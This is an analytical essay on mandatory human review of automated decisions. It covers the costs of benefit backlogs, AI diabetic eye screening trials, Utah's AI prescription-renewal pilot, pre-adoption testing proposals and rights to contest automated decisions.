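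Some variation is harder to classify as error. Two judges may agree that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court but disagree about whether that justifies detention. Neither is wrong about the facts. Angelova and colleagues deliberately avoid counting this as an error by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Even if every judge in the city became as good as the best 10%, defendants with the same risk could still get different results, because the best judges are spread across the whole range from strict to lenient.

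The defendant's outcome still depends on luck. Anyone defending this has to argue that people reasonably disagree about how much risk a community should accept, and that judges should be free to act on their own views in each case. That argument is more persuasive for sentencing, where the law gives judges several aims to balance, than for bail in this city, where the law gives them only one and a legislature could set the same threshold for everyone.

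## What mandatory review costs in delay, backlog and access

Human review takes time even when it improves every decision, and everyone further back in the queue has to wait. For someone who needs a payment to cover rent, a slightly less reliable answer today may be better than the right answer in five weeks. Critics who want more automation count this delay as a harm that mandates cause. This is harder to show in a real agency than in an example, because staff shortages, old software or fraud checks may be causing the wait.

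### How a backlog grows

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a week, and the law requires a person to spend 15 minutes on each. The reviews take 2,500 hours a week. If each reviewer has 30 productive hours a week, the agency needs about 83 reviewers.

The agency has 70 reviewers, who decide 8,400 of the 10,000 claims it receives each week, so the backlog grows by 1,600 claims a week. After 26 weeks the backlog is 41,600 claims, and a new claimant waits about five weeks before anyone opens the file. After a year the wait is about ten weeks, although the agency is only 16% short of the staff it needs.

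Hiring the missing reviewers at that point stops the queue from growing but hardly shortens it. The table shows how long different numbers of reviewers would take to clear the 41,600 claims while new ones keep arriving.

| Reviewers | Claims decided per week | Weekly change in backlog | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 8,400 | +1,600 | Never |
| 84 | 10,080 | −80 | 10 years |
| 97 | 11,640 | −1,640 | 25 weeks |
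| 110 | 13,200 | −3,200 | 13 weeks |

Managers who can't hire may shorten the reviews instead. The 70 reviewers could keep up with new claims if they spent 12.6 minutes on each, but to clear the backlog within 26 weeks as well, they would have to spend just under 11. To save that time, they may skip an attached dismissal letter they would otherwise have read. In the worst case, they approve whatever the software recommends, and the agency still pays for 2,100 hours of review a week.

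Surges make the problem much worse. If a recession doubles the number of claims, the agency can buy more computing power within days, but 84 reviewers would fall behind by almost 10,000 claims a week, just when many people have lost their income.

Removing the reviewer reduces delays only if review is the bottleneck. If most claimants take three weeks to send in their documents, automating the decision won't shorten those three weeks.

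### California's unemployment claims

In April 2020, as businesses closed because of COVID-19, Californians filed about 13 times as many unemployment claims as a year earlier. Payments ran late, and the governor sent a team to the agency responsible, the Employment Development Department (EDD). The team leaders' report, *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* (Richardson and Pahlka, 2020), put the average at 60,368 online claims a day in one August week. EDD's software sent 40% of them, about 24,000 a day, to staff, who had never managed more than 2,400 a day. An experienced processor could complete 24 claims a day, so keeping up would have taken about 1,000 experienced processors.

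The California State Auditor (2021) found that EDD could not file 48% of online claims automatically in the first six months of the surge. More than 800,000 people who claimed regular benefits between April and September waited over 21 days for their first payment.

Manual processing clearly delayed payments, but EDD already filed about half of its claims automatically and was not following a law that required a person to review every one. Identity checks accounted for 78% of the claims that went to staff, and trivial differences, such as a middle initial missing from Social Security records, could trigger one. Richardson and Pahlka asked EDD to switch off some of these triggers until it had a better identity check. EDD delayed because it feared fraud, and in late August hundreds of thousands more claims went to staff.

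Staffing and software contributed too. In a letter to the governor, EDD (2020) admitted that it had begun the year staffed for an unemployment rate of 3.9%. The rate reached 16.2% in April. EDD's database could not hold some long addresses, so letters to those claimants would have come back undelivered. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) attributes the delays to the programme's design. Employers pay for it and save money when fewer former workers claim, while the federal government presses states to avoid wrong payments. Both pressures encourage long checks, and 15% to 20% of applicants face delays even in normal times.

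The identity checks found little fraud. Staff judged 804 of 183,167 cases from May to July to involve imposters, or 0.44% (the team's report misprints this as .04%). Some of the 804 were probably genuine claimants, since the appeals board overturned 53% of the identity decisions that reached it in the first half of the year. The count may also miss some fraud, because tens of thousands of people never answered EDD's requests for proof. EDD assumed they were fraudsters, but Richardson and Pahlka, who had seen unopened mail in its field offices, thought many might have replied or given up.

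In October 2020 EDD automated its identity check through an outside service, ID.me. This sped up most claims and helped raise the share of online claims that EDD filed automatically from about 57% to more than 90%. But about 144,000 legitimate claimants, a fifth of those who tried, could not prove their identity through the service and had to claim by phone or on paper, which took longer.

EDD had also saved time by suspending most eligibility decisions. The auditor thinks the backlog would otherwise have been even larger, but the suspension left 12.7 million possible problems to investigate later, affecting up to 2.4 million people.

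Published backlog figures can overstate how many claims were waiting on EDD. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overseeing Improvements at EDD During COVID-19* (2020) gives a total of 1.6 million unpaid claims in late September. The auditor later found that EDD's public count included people it had already paid and people who still had to send in a form. Of the 685,700 claims in the December count, fewer than 20,000 were unpaid because EDD still had work to do on them.

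So California's experience supports the arithmetic of backlogs but doesn't show that a mandate caused one. It does suggest that a law sending all 60,368 daily claims to staff would have required about 2,500 experienced processors. Automation hasn't ended the complaints. CBS News' *California EDD faces surge in claims as residents struggle to get benefits* (2026) describes new difficulties in August, and the California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department—Unemployment Insurance Claims* sets out plans to investigate the cause of the current backlog.

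### Who may decide on food assistance

American food assistance has a rule closer to a mandate. When states certify that a household qualifies, federal law requires them to use staff hired under merit-system rules, which are meant to prevent political patronage. States can't hand that decision to a contractor's call centre. The rule is much older than current AI and is mainly about who employs the people deciding.

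The staffing rule could cause delay during a surge in claims, because a state that is short of reviewers can't fill the gap with temporary contractors. But other people, or software, can prepare the files. If this cut the time for each decision in the example from 15 minutes to 12, the same 70 reviewers could decide 10,500 claims a week and the backlog would start to shrink. Low pay, unfilled posts or old computers could also make decisions late. To show that the staffing rule was responsible, researchers would have to compare similar offices with and without it.

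### Eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. In many screening programmes someone photographs the patient's eyes, and a human grader reads the photographs days or weeks later. Some AI systems, which regulators have authorised after accuracy testing, can read them while the patient is still at the clinic.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in a crowded clinic in Bangladesh that came close to testing mandatory review. An AI examined 993 patients with diabetes who had no symptoms or history of eye disease. On 51 randomly selected clinic days, patients whom the AI cleared could leave without seeing a specialist. On the other 54 days, every patient saw one. The clinic completed 1.59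 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour on days when cleared patients could leave, compared with 1.14 on days when everyone saw a specialist.

The specialists worked at the same pace on both kinds of day, completing about 1.12 of these visits an hour. The gain came from the 331 patients whom the AI dealt with alone, which freed their places for other people. A clinic with empty appointments would not have gained in this way.

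More visits also didn't lead to more treatment. The clinic scheduled 0.61 eye treatments a day on the AI days and 0.70 on the other days, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI missed about 6% of the disease that human graders found, and a patient it wrongly cleared would have gone home untreated. The trial involved only three specialists, and at least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the AI.

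The reported effect was much larger in an American trial, described in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 81 young people an AI eye exam during a visit to their diabetes clinic. They referred another 83 to an eye-care provider and explained why the exam mattered. Everyone in the first group completed the exam, but only 22% of the second group did within six months.

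Most of this gap may come from the extra appointment the second group had to arrange and attend, rather than from human judgment. The clinic could have spared them that appointment by photographing their eyes and sending the pictures to a human grader. Wolf and colleagues, whose affiliations also include the AI's maker, considered using that as the comparison but chose the standard referral.

The AI flagged 25 of the 81 young people. Based on accuracy figures from a retina specialist's review of the images, about 15 of the 25 had no disease. If a person had checked only the flagged photographs, some of those 15 might have avoided an unnecessary appointment, without delaying results for the 56 people the AI didn't flag.

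*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026), a review of six studies, describes a Rwandan trial by Mathenge and colleagues that isolates the effect of waiting. The trial included 275 patients whom the AI had selected for referral. About half received their result immediately, and the rest received theirs by text or phone three to five days later, after a human had graded the photographs. Of those told immediately, 51.5% attended their follow-up appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

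Here the human step seems to have led some patients to miss care, and the effect could be larger where results take longer. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, human grading there typically takes two to four weeks. But Leigh and colleagues point out that human graders could also give immediate results, at the clinic or over a live link. A mandate would cause this delay only where no grader was available in time. Across the six studies, the largest gains came where clinics switched from referring every patient with diabetes to referring only those the AI flagged.

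Removing the clinician also removes a source of correction. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* observes that autonomous readers maximise access but lose continual feedback. If nobody looks at the photographs of patients who were sent home, the clinic may not notice that the AI has started to miss disease.

### Clearing criminal records

Many American states let people clear old convictions from their records but require them to petition. Prescott and Starr (2020), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, found that only 6.5% of people in Michigan had cleared their records within five years of becoming eligible. Chien, in *America's Paper Prisons* (2020), calls the difference between those who qualify for such relief and those who receive it the "second chance gap".

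The Paper Prisons Initiative, a research project based on Chien's idea, calculated the gap for Connecticut. A "clean slate" bill would have made about 266,000 people eligible to clear convictions. At the existing rate, the state would have needed 425 years to reach them all.

Lobel cites Chien's work in support of a duty to automate, but human review can't explain why it would take 425 years to reach all 266,000 people at the existing rate of about 625 a year. At 15 minutes per person, 43 clerks could review them all in a year. The rate was low because few people got as far as a decision. An automatic system searches the state's own records and clears those that qualify, so nobody has to apply. The state could still have clerks approve each result and reach nearly everyone.

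A clerk might help with some of the problems Chien expects. Poor data and unpaid court debts can leave eligible people out of an automatic process, and a clerk could correct a faulty entry. Chien also warns that clearing only minor offences could widen racial disparities among people with records, even while narrowing them in the general population. Only legislators could change which offences qualify.

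### Human operators in driverless trucks

Some rules require a person to be present in a machine rather than to review its decisions. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill in September 2024. Lobel, who agrees with the first veto, writes that supporters presented the 2023 bill as both a safety measure and protection for the state's 60,000 truckers.

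These reasons need different evidence. If the operator is there for safety, regulators should compare crashes with and without one, and drop the requirement if the operator doesn't reduce them. Lobel argues that a trucker's override could make the road less safe, and cites a federal estimate that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. That estimate is about vehicles driven by people, so it doesn't show how often self-driving trucks would crash or whether someone watching from the cab would prevent any of those crashes.

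If the aim of requiring an operator is to protect jobs, legislators should not relax the rule merely because the trucks have become safer. The operator then has what Crootof and colleagues call a "warm body" role, and legislators should ask whether the wage helps truckers more than retraining or income support would, though they may still prefer to keep the operator.

An operator also limits how long a truck can run. Federal rules allow truckers 11 hours of driving before a long rest. If the same limit applied to operators, a truck with one operator would stand idle for about half the day. But when Newsom vetoed the bills, California's motor vehicle regulations were already keeping driverless trucks off the state's roads, because they excluded heavy autonomous vehicles with or without an operator.

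Drones are a more direct example of a human-operator rule limiting a service. Lobel complains that federal rules slowed deliveries by requiring drones to stay within an operator's view, which limited how far they could fly.

### When delay protects people

Delay hurts people who are waiting for money but may help people who are about to lose it. If a benefit continues until an official has reviewed the decision to stop it, a slow review leaves the claimant better off.

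In an attempt to stop fraud, California's EDD stopped payments on 1.1 million flagged claims without warning, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2022). More than 600,000 people with legitimate claims eventually unfroze their accounts, after weeks without payment. The California State Senate's *EDD Systemic Failure Timeline* (2024), a party caucus document, seems to describe the same episode. It says an algorithm flagged about a million claims and EDD suspended them all without reviewing them.

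If the law had required a review before each suspension, those 600,000 people would have kept their income. But at 2,400 claims a day, the reviews would have taken about 460 working days. If none of the other 500,000 claimants was entitled to anything, paying them the usual average of $330 a week would have cost about $165 million a week. Writing to all 1.1 million first and suspending only those who didn't answer would have cost much less than reviewing every claim and protected many of the people entitled to payment.

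Defenders of mandates can also argue that governments should pay for enough reviewers to make review fast. That is reasonable when the number of claims is steady, but it works less well in a surge, because new staff need training. EDD had its most experienced processors train new ones, which left them too little time for claims. A government could keep reviewers in reserve, but it would have to pay them through years when they had little to do. Legislators who mandate review without providing that money are also choosing the delays that follow.

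It also matters who benefits from the time that automation saves. Suppose the agency in the example stops reviewing claims and wrongly refuses 50 more people a week. It saves 2,500 hours, or 50 hours for each extra error, which is more than enough to investigate complaints properly. But the agency may cut its budget instead, so that taxpayers get the savings while those 50 people are still wrongly refused. In the Bangladeshi clinic, patients did benefit, because the specialists kept working and others were waiting to see them. A legislature that drops a review requirement could make the agency spend part of the savings on correcting mistakes.

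### Approvals and refusals

Speed is a much better argument for automating approvals than for automating refusals. Faster approval gets claimants their money sooner, while faster refusal only lets them appeal or look for help elsewhere sooner. If a refusal is wrong, the claimant goes without the money, whereas a wrong approval mostly costs the agency, which can investigate after paying.

Approvals may also take up most of the reviewers' time. If the software would approve 8,000 of the 10,000 weekly claims, reviewing those approvals takes 2,000 of the 2,500 hours. One attraction of automating approvals only is that the 70 reviewers could then spend about an hour on each of the 2,000 proposed refusals and still keep up. People whose claims the software proposed to refuse would still have to wait for a review, but some of them would get the money because of it.

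Having people decide denials doesn't guarantee that the denials are correct. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, more than half of EDD's appealed denials are overturned, compared with less than a quarter in the rest of the country. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so this is not the error rate for all denials, but it is a poor result for an agency that checked so much by hand.

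Fast approvals also carry risks, because fraudsters can learn which claims the software accepts. The California administration estimated that $18.7 billion of pandemic benefit fraud, 94% of the total, may have occurred in temporary federal programmes, which lacked the basic safeguards of the state's regular scheme. Honest claimants can suffer too if the agency later asks for its money back, which may be worse than a refusal for someone who has already spent it. For eight weeks in 2020, EDD stopped requiring people to certify that they were still eligible, and the California State Auditor found that this left nearly 1.7 million people at risk of having to repay benefits.

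In medicine, a quick, favorable decision can be dangerous. If an AI clears a patient, the patient goes home sooner, just as a claimant gets a benefit sooner if an AI approves it. But if the AI has missed a disease, the patient is harmed. Unlike a claimant who has been refused a benefit, the patient may not know there is anything to dispute until their sight begins to fail.

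## Testing and public justification before a system is adopted

It is best to find out whether a diagnostic AI misses disease before using it on patients. Green wants governments to test every algorithm before they use it in high-stakes decisions. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and get approval from the public or a body that answers to the public.

### Green's two stages

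The agency must establish in its written report whether the algorithm should play any part in the decision and, if so, how staff should work with it.

Some uses cross a "red line" and fail immediately. Green's examples are police facial recognition and predictive policing, which Green would ban no matter how accurate they became. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs. Green thinks algorithms may suit decisions that follow fixed rules and "pure prediction problems", but not decisions that require balancing a prediction against other aims.

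The agency also considers whether the algorithm is trustworthy, which for Green means that it gives validated and reliable advice, whether or not people trust it. Tests must show that it is accurate and fair for this particular task, and that the outcome it predicts can be measured reasonably well. Outsiders must be able to inspect its code, its training data and how its developers built it. Secrecy alone would disqualify COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case. The standard is stricter when a wrong prediction could do more harm.

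Green combines discretion and trustworthiness in a grid. The examples here are illustrations added to Green's rules.

| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **The algorithm is not trustworthy** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit. *Example: checking whether a claimant has a job, with software that relies on an outdated database.* | People decide alone. *Example: choosing a prison sentence, when the only tool available is a poorly tested risk score.* |
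| **The algorithm is trustworthy** | The algorithm decides, alone or with some supervision. *Example: calculating a pension from complete contribution records.* | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit. *Example: deciding whether to investigate a family, with a well-tested risk score.* |

For the pension, Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse, which fits the evidence on people who check accurate systems.

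The grid is hard to apply because the amount of discretion a decision needs depends on how its purpose is defined. Bail decisions need little discretion if judges only have to predict who will miss court, but much more if they must also weigh each defendant's liberty. The agency that wants the software chooses the definition, so outsiders need a chance to dispute it.

If the agency plans to have staff oversee the algorithm, it must also show that they can do so. None of the policies Green studied required such evidence before a system came into use. Green proposes running laboratory experiments first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would do the job. The agency may go ahead only if the results suggest that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that they can oversee it as intended. It must also plan to monitor staff once the system is in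 use, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment on the Loomis warnings resembles the first round of testing Green proposes. If Wisconsin had run it beforehand, the court would have learned that the warnings did not change laypeople's bail decisions, and could have tested them on judges before relying on them.

Laboratory results may not carry over to an office, because participants know that someone is watching and have no queue of other cases. Field trials like the one in Colorado's child-protection service give better evidence, but the county had to use the tool on real families to run the trial. Green's sequence doesn't clearly allow for such trials. A legislature could add a limited approval that covers only a trial.

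The second stage is public review. For cities, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A department that wants surveillance technology must publish a report on the technology's uses, impacts and governance. The City Council discusses the report at an open meeting and votes on whether to allow the technology. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the "notice-and-comment" procedure that American agencies follow when they make regulations. The agency publishes its proposal, invites comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. Courts can check whether the agency took the comments seriously.

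These two models give the public very different amounts of power. Elected councillors in Cambridge can reject a system. Under notice-and-comment, the agency hears objections and makes the decision itself, so this version of the proposal provides for review but doesn't require outside approval.

Green also expects a published justification to change who takes the blame. After a wrongful refusal, people could ask why the agency adopted the system, not only whether the case handler checked it properly. In Green's view, managers who had no evidence that their staff could oversee the system should not be able to blame them for failing to do so.

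### What the agency or developer has to prove

Green's proposal covers government, while a similar one by Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), also covers private companies. Under their proposal, a high-risk system would be unlawful until its developer had justified it to a licensing authority by showing that the system is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its purpose and legal basis are legitimate.

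The default matters most when the evidence is poor. Normally, someone harmed by a secret lending algorithm must learn enough about it to show that it broke the law. Under Malgieri and Pasquale's rule, missing evidence would keep the algorithm out of use. But a developer can't prove that a tool is fair in general, because a tool can satisfy one measure of fairness and fail another, as the bail example with two groups showed. The authority would have to say which measure counts.

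In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan (2023) ask more specific questions about software that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and bases a decision on the prediction. This category includes bail scores, but not programs that check whether a claimant has a job or AI that looks for existing eye disease.

They identify seven problems with this way of making decisions that could all affect a bail tool. Even if the tool correctly predicts that someone will miss court, jail may not be the best response, because a text-message reminder might be enough. The tool may predict arrests, which are recorded, although the court cares about crimes. Its developers may have trained it on people unlike those it now scores. Some reasons people miss court are impossible to foresee. The tool may work less well for some groups, and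 defendants may have no way to contest their scores. Finally, people who learn what lowers a score may lower theirs without becoming less risky.

A vendor who offers only an accuracy figure has addressed very few of these points. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes a related set of questions, based on validity theory, which social scientists use to judge whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Developers would record their answers when deciding whether to build a tool at all.

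However, several of the seven problems also affect a judge who guesses which defendants will come back to court. Lobel's complaint that legislators demand proof from machines but not from the people the machines would replace applies here, because Green defaults to human decision-making in doubtful cases, even where nobody has tested the humans. A fairer justification would report how often existing staff get the same cases wrong.

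### A trial of an AI that works without a doctor

Medicine has the most developed form of testing before use. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It was the first AI system in the country that could make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result.

The FDA relied on a trial that Abramoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Office staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a short training course. The developer could not change the software during the trial. Expert graders at a separate centre used more detailed images to determine which patients had retinopathy.

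Of the 819 patients with complete results, the AI detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It exceeded both targets the researchers had set in advance, which were 85% and 82.5%. But the trial included only about 200 diseased patients, so the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, and the true rate could still have been below the target.

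The trial tested the system in the kind of setting where clinics would use it, with the kind of staff who would operate it. Nobody had to show that a reviewer could catch the AI's errors, because the plan didn't depend on human review. The trial did not compare the AI with an ordinary doctor or track whether patients later received treatment. Abramoff also founded the company that makes the system.

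### How much a clean test proves

If a benefits agency tests its software on 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no serious errors, the software could still get one claim in a hundred seriously wrong.

If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Statisticians usually reject only rates that would make the result less likely than 5%, so finding no serious errors in 300 cases rules out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 serious errors in a million decisions. After *n* cases with no serious errors, the highest rate still plausible is about 3/n.

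| Test cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. Whether 300 cases are enough depends on how often staff make serious errors. If they make them in 2% of claims, 300 cases without a serious error are good evidence that the software does better. If they make them in 0.1%, the agency needs at least 3,000 such cases to draw the same conclusion.

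Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose one claimant in 200 has worked abroad and the software refuses all of them. A random test of 300 claims has a 22% chance of including no such claimant, and the testers would then miss a fault that affects 5,000 people in every million. They can reduce this risk by deliberately collecting unusual cases. Abramoff and colleagues did something similar by recruiting extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, who were more likely to have eye disease. But testers can only do this for problems they have thought of.

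### Utah's prescription pilot

An agency can test a system on more cases by putting it into use while people still check everything it does, then withdrawing the checks in stages. Utah began a pilot of this kind in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its professional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy terms.

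Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI may renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs during a 12-month period. The drugs range from vitamins to blood thinners but include no controlled substances. Patients prove their identity, photograph the bottle or label, and answer questions about side effects, symptoms and other medicines.

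For the first 250 patients, a physician must approve each prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI issues renewals itself and physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any stage, and the AI must refer complicated cases to one.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase in August. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the rest. So out of every 100 requests, the AI working alone would have renewed six or seven that a physician wanted to look into further.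 Physicians thought 31% of the cases the AI referred to them didn't need their review.

The first physician approved 91% of the renewals. After a second physician reviewed the disputed ones, the share approved by at least one physician rose to 97%. That figure is biased upward because the renewals the first physician approved did not get a second review, which might have found problems among them too. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom it never asked about. The state has since started an independent review.

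The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's update at about three months, mentions no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible weaknesses, but the office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

If none of the 250 patients in the first phase has a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The 1,000 patients in the second phase would therefore add a great deal of evidence, provided physicians review every case. Doctronic's plan may have changed, because Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. Finding no serious errors in 100 patients would rule out only rates above 3%.

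The agreement also lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score that the AI must reach. The phases end after a certain number of patients. The office can stop the pilot at any time, but a pass mark agreed in advance, like the one in the eye-disease trial, would make it harder to excuse a disappointing result.

Utah did much less of what Green wants in the second stage. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was a controlled test and that a physician was still reviewing every refill. According to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the five people overseeing the programme were AI specialists and none was a doctor. The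 state has since formed a working group with the board. It has also brought in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

The state has also extended the method to first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI made by Nolla Health chooses a first treatment for acne. Physicians approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 500 daily after they are issued, and then check a weekly sample. Choosing a treatment takes more judgment than renewing one, yet fewer patients get the advance check. The risks are otherwise lower, because the AI can offer only topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne.

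A state can waive only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne system might be a medical device that needs FDA review. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). So not every medical AI in the United States goes through a trial like the one IDx-DR had to pass.

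### Canada's self-assessments

Since 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required a federal department to complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it uses a system to make or support decisions about people. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels carry stricter duties. The department must publish the result.

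Officials complete the questionnaire for their own system, and their answers can determine whether a human must make the final decision. This requirement starts at level three, for scores above 50%. A department that claims enough precautions gets a 15% reduction, so a system that would have scored 55% can drop to level two and avoid the requirement. One of the precautions that earns points is letting staff override the system. Green would demand evidence that they override it in the right cases, but the department doesn't have to provide it.

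Compliance is hard to judge. In 2024, a register compiled by the researcher Joanna Redden and colleagues listed about 300 automated tools in the federal government, while departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. The public can therefore examine very few of the government's justifications. Departments did not necessarily ignore the rule in all the other cases, because many tools don't make decisions about individuals and some are older than the directive. Counting assessments also can't show whether the answers in them are accurate. Someone independent would have to answer the questions again for a sample of systems and compare the scores.

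Under the EU's AI Act, providers will check their own compliance for most of the uses it treats as high-risk, including benefit eligibility. Malgieri and Pasquale regard the Act as a first attempt at licensing and want to strengthen it, partly by making the justifications more transparent.

### When approval goes out of date

An agency approves one version of a system after testing it on one group of people, but the system and the people it is used on can both change. Software that worked well on claims from a time of low unemployment may do badly in a recession, when people with unusual work histories apply in large numbers. An agency that builds on another company's language model may receive a new version without asking for one.

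After the pilot's results on excessive caution, Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications. This might help patients, but the rate at which physicians agreed with the system would then describe an older, more cautious version. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received.

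Agencies can keep a set of test cases and run every new version of the software on them before it affects anyone. They should add new cases regularly and keep the cases secret from the vendor, who could otherwise adjust the software to pass. These tests would catch many changes in the software but not changes in who applies, which an agency can detect only by checking decisions after deployment.

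Public review has its own weaknesses. Green admits that getting the public to take part in governing algorithms is still an open challenge. A vendor has much more reason to attend a council meeting about benefit software than a person who will apply for unemployment benefit next year. Councillors may also be unable to tell a good test from a bad one. Independent experts could help with that, but they can't decide for the public whether police should scan crowds.

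Review also takes time. Suppose staff wrongly refuse 6% of an agency's 10,000 weekly claims and new software would wrongly refuse 3%. During a 26-week approval process, staff would wrongly refuse 7,800 more claims than the software would have. If the software would instead have wrongly refused 9%, and reviewers discovered this, the same delay would have prevented 7,800 wrongful refusals. A long review is therefore worthwhile only where it has a real chance of changing the decision. An agency replacing a simple calculation with a well-tested program could reasonably get a short review, while software that accuses people of fraud should wait for a longer one.

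## Contestation and appeal on request

Even a well-tested system will refuse some people it should have accepted. An agency can let the software make the first decision and have staff review only the cases of people who object. Large online platforms in the EU already work this way under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which forbids them to decide users' complaints solely by automated means.

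The applicant in the benefits example can tell a reviewer that the employment database is out of date, but no reviewer will open the file unless the applicant objects.

### Four forms of the right

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should be able to contest automated decisions, in addition to any rules that govern whole systems. They classify contestation rights along two axes, as *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) explains. The first is how much of the procedure is fixed in advance. A "contestation rule" specifies details such as what notice people receive and how long each side has to act, while a "contestation standard" establishes only that people may contest a decision and leaves the procedure to whoever applies it. The second is whether the right provides only a process or also gives people grounds for challenging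 the decision.

| | Process only | Process and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | Applicants may contest an automated refusal. | Applicants may contest a refusal that relies on inaccurate records. |
| **Rule** | Applicants have 60 days to contest a refusal, and the agency has 30 days to reply. | The same deadlines apply, and the agency must reverse any refusal that relies on an inaccurate record. |

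The GDPR's right to contest is close to the top left cell, since Article 22 sets no deadline and lists no grounds for contesting a decision. The US Fair Credit Billing Act, another of Kaminski and Urban's case studies, is close to the bottom right. It gives cardholders 60 days to dispute a charge and card companies at most 90 days to resolve the dispute, and it lists the billing errors that count. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, because anyone can see that a company has missed a deadline, but they are harder to write for decisions as varied as loans and parole. Britain and Colorado have also passed laws giving people rights to contest automated decisions.

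Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The six months start when the platform informs the user of its decision, according to the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms. A user therefore usually has to argue that the platform misapplied its own rules.

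### What a working appeal needs

The applicant must first learn that the agency has refused the claim, that software made the decision and that they can object to it. American constitutional law requires this notice to be understandable. *Challenging the Machine*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, says that the chance to object must also suit people's "capacities and circumstances". A letter in English and a phone line open during working hours would not suit an applicant who reads only Spanish, or one who is deaf.

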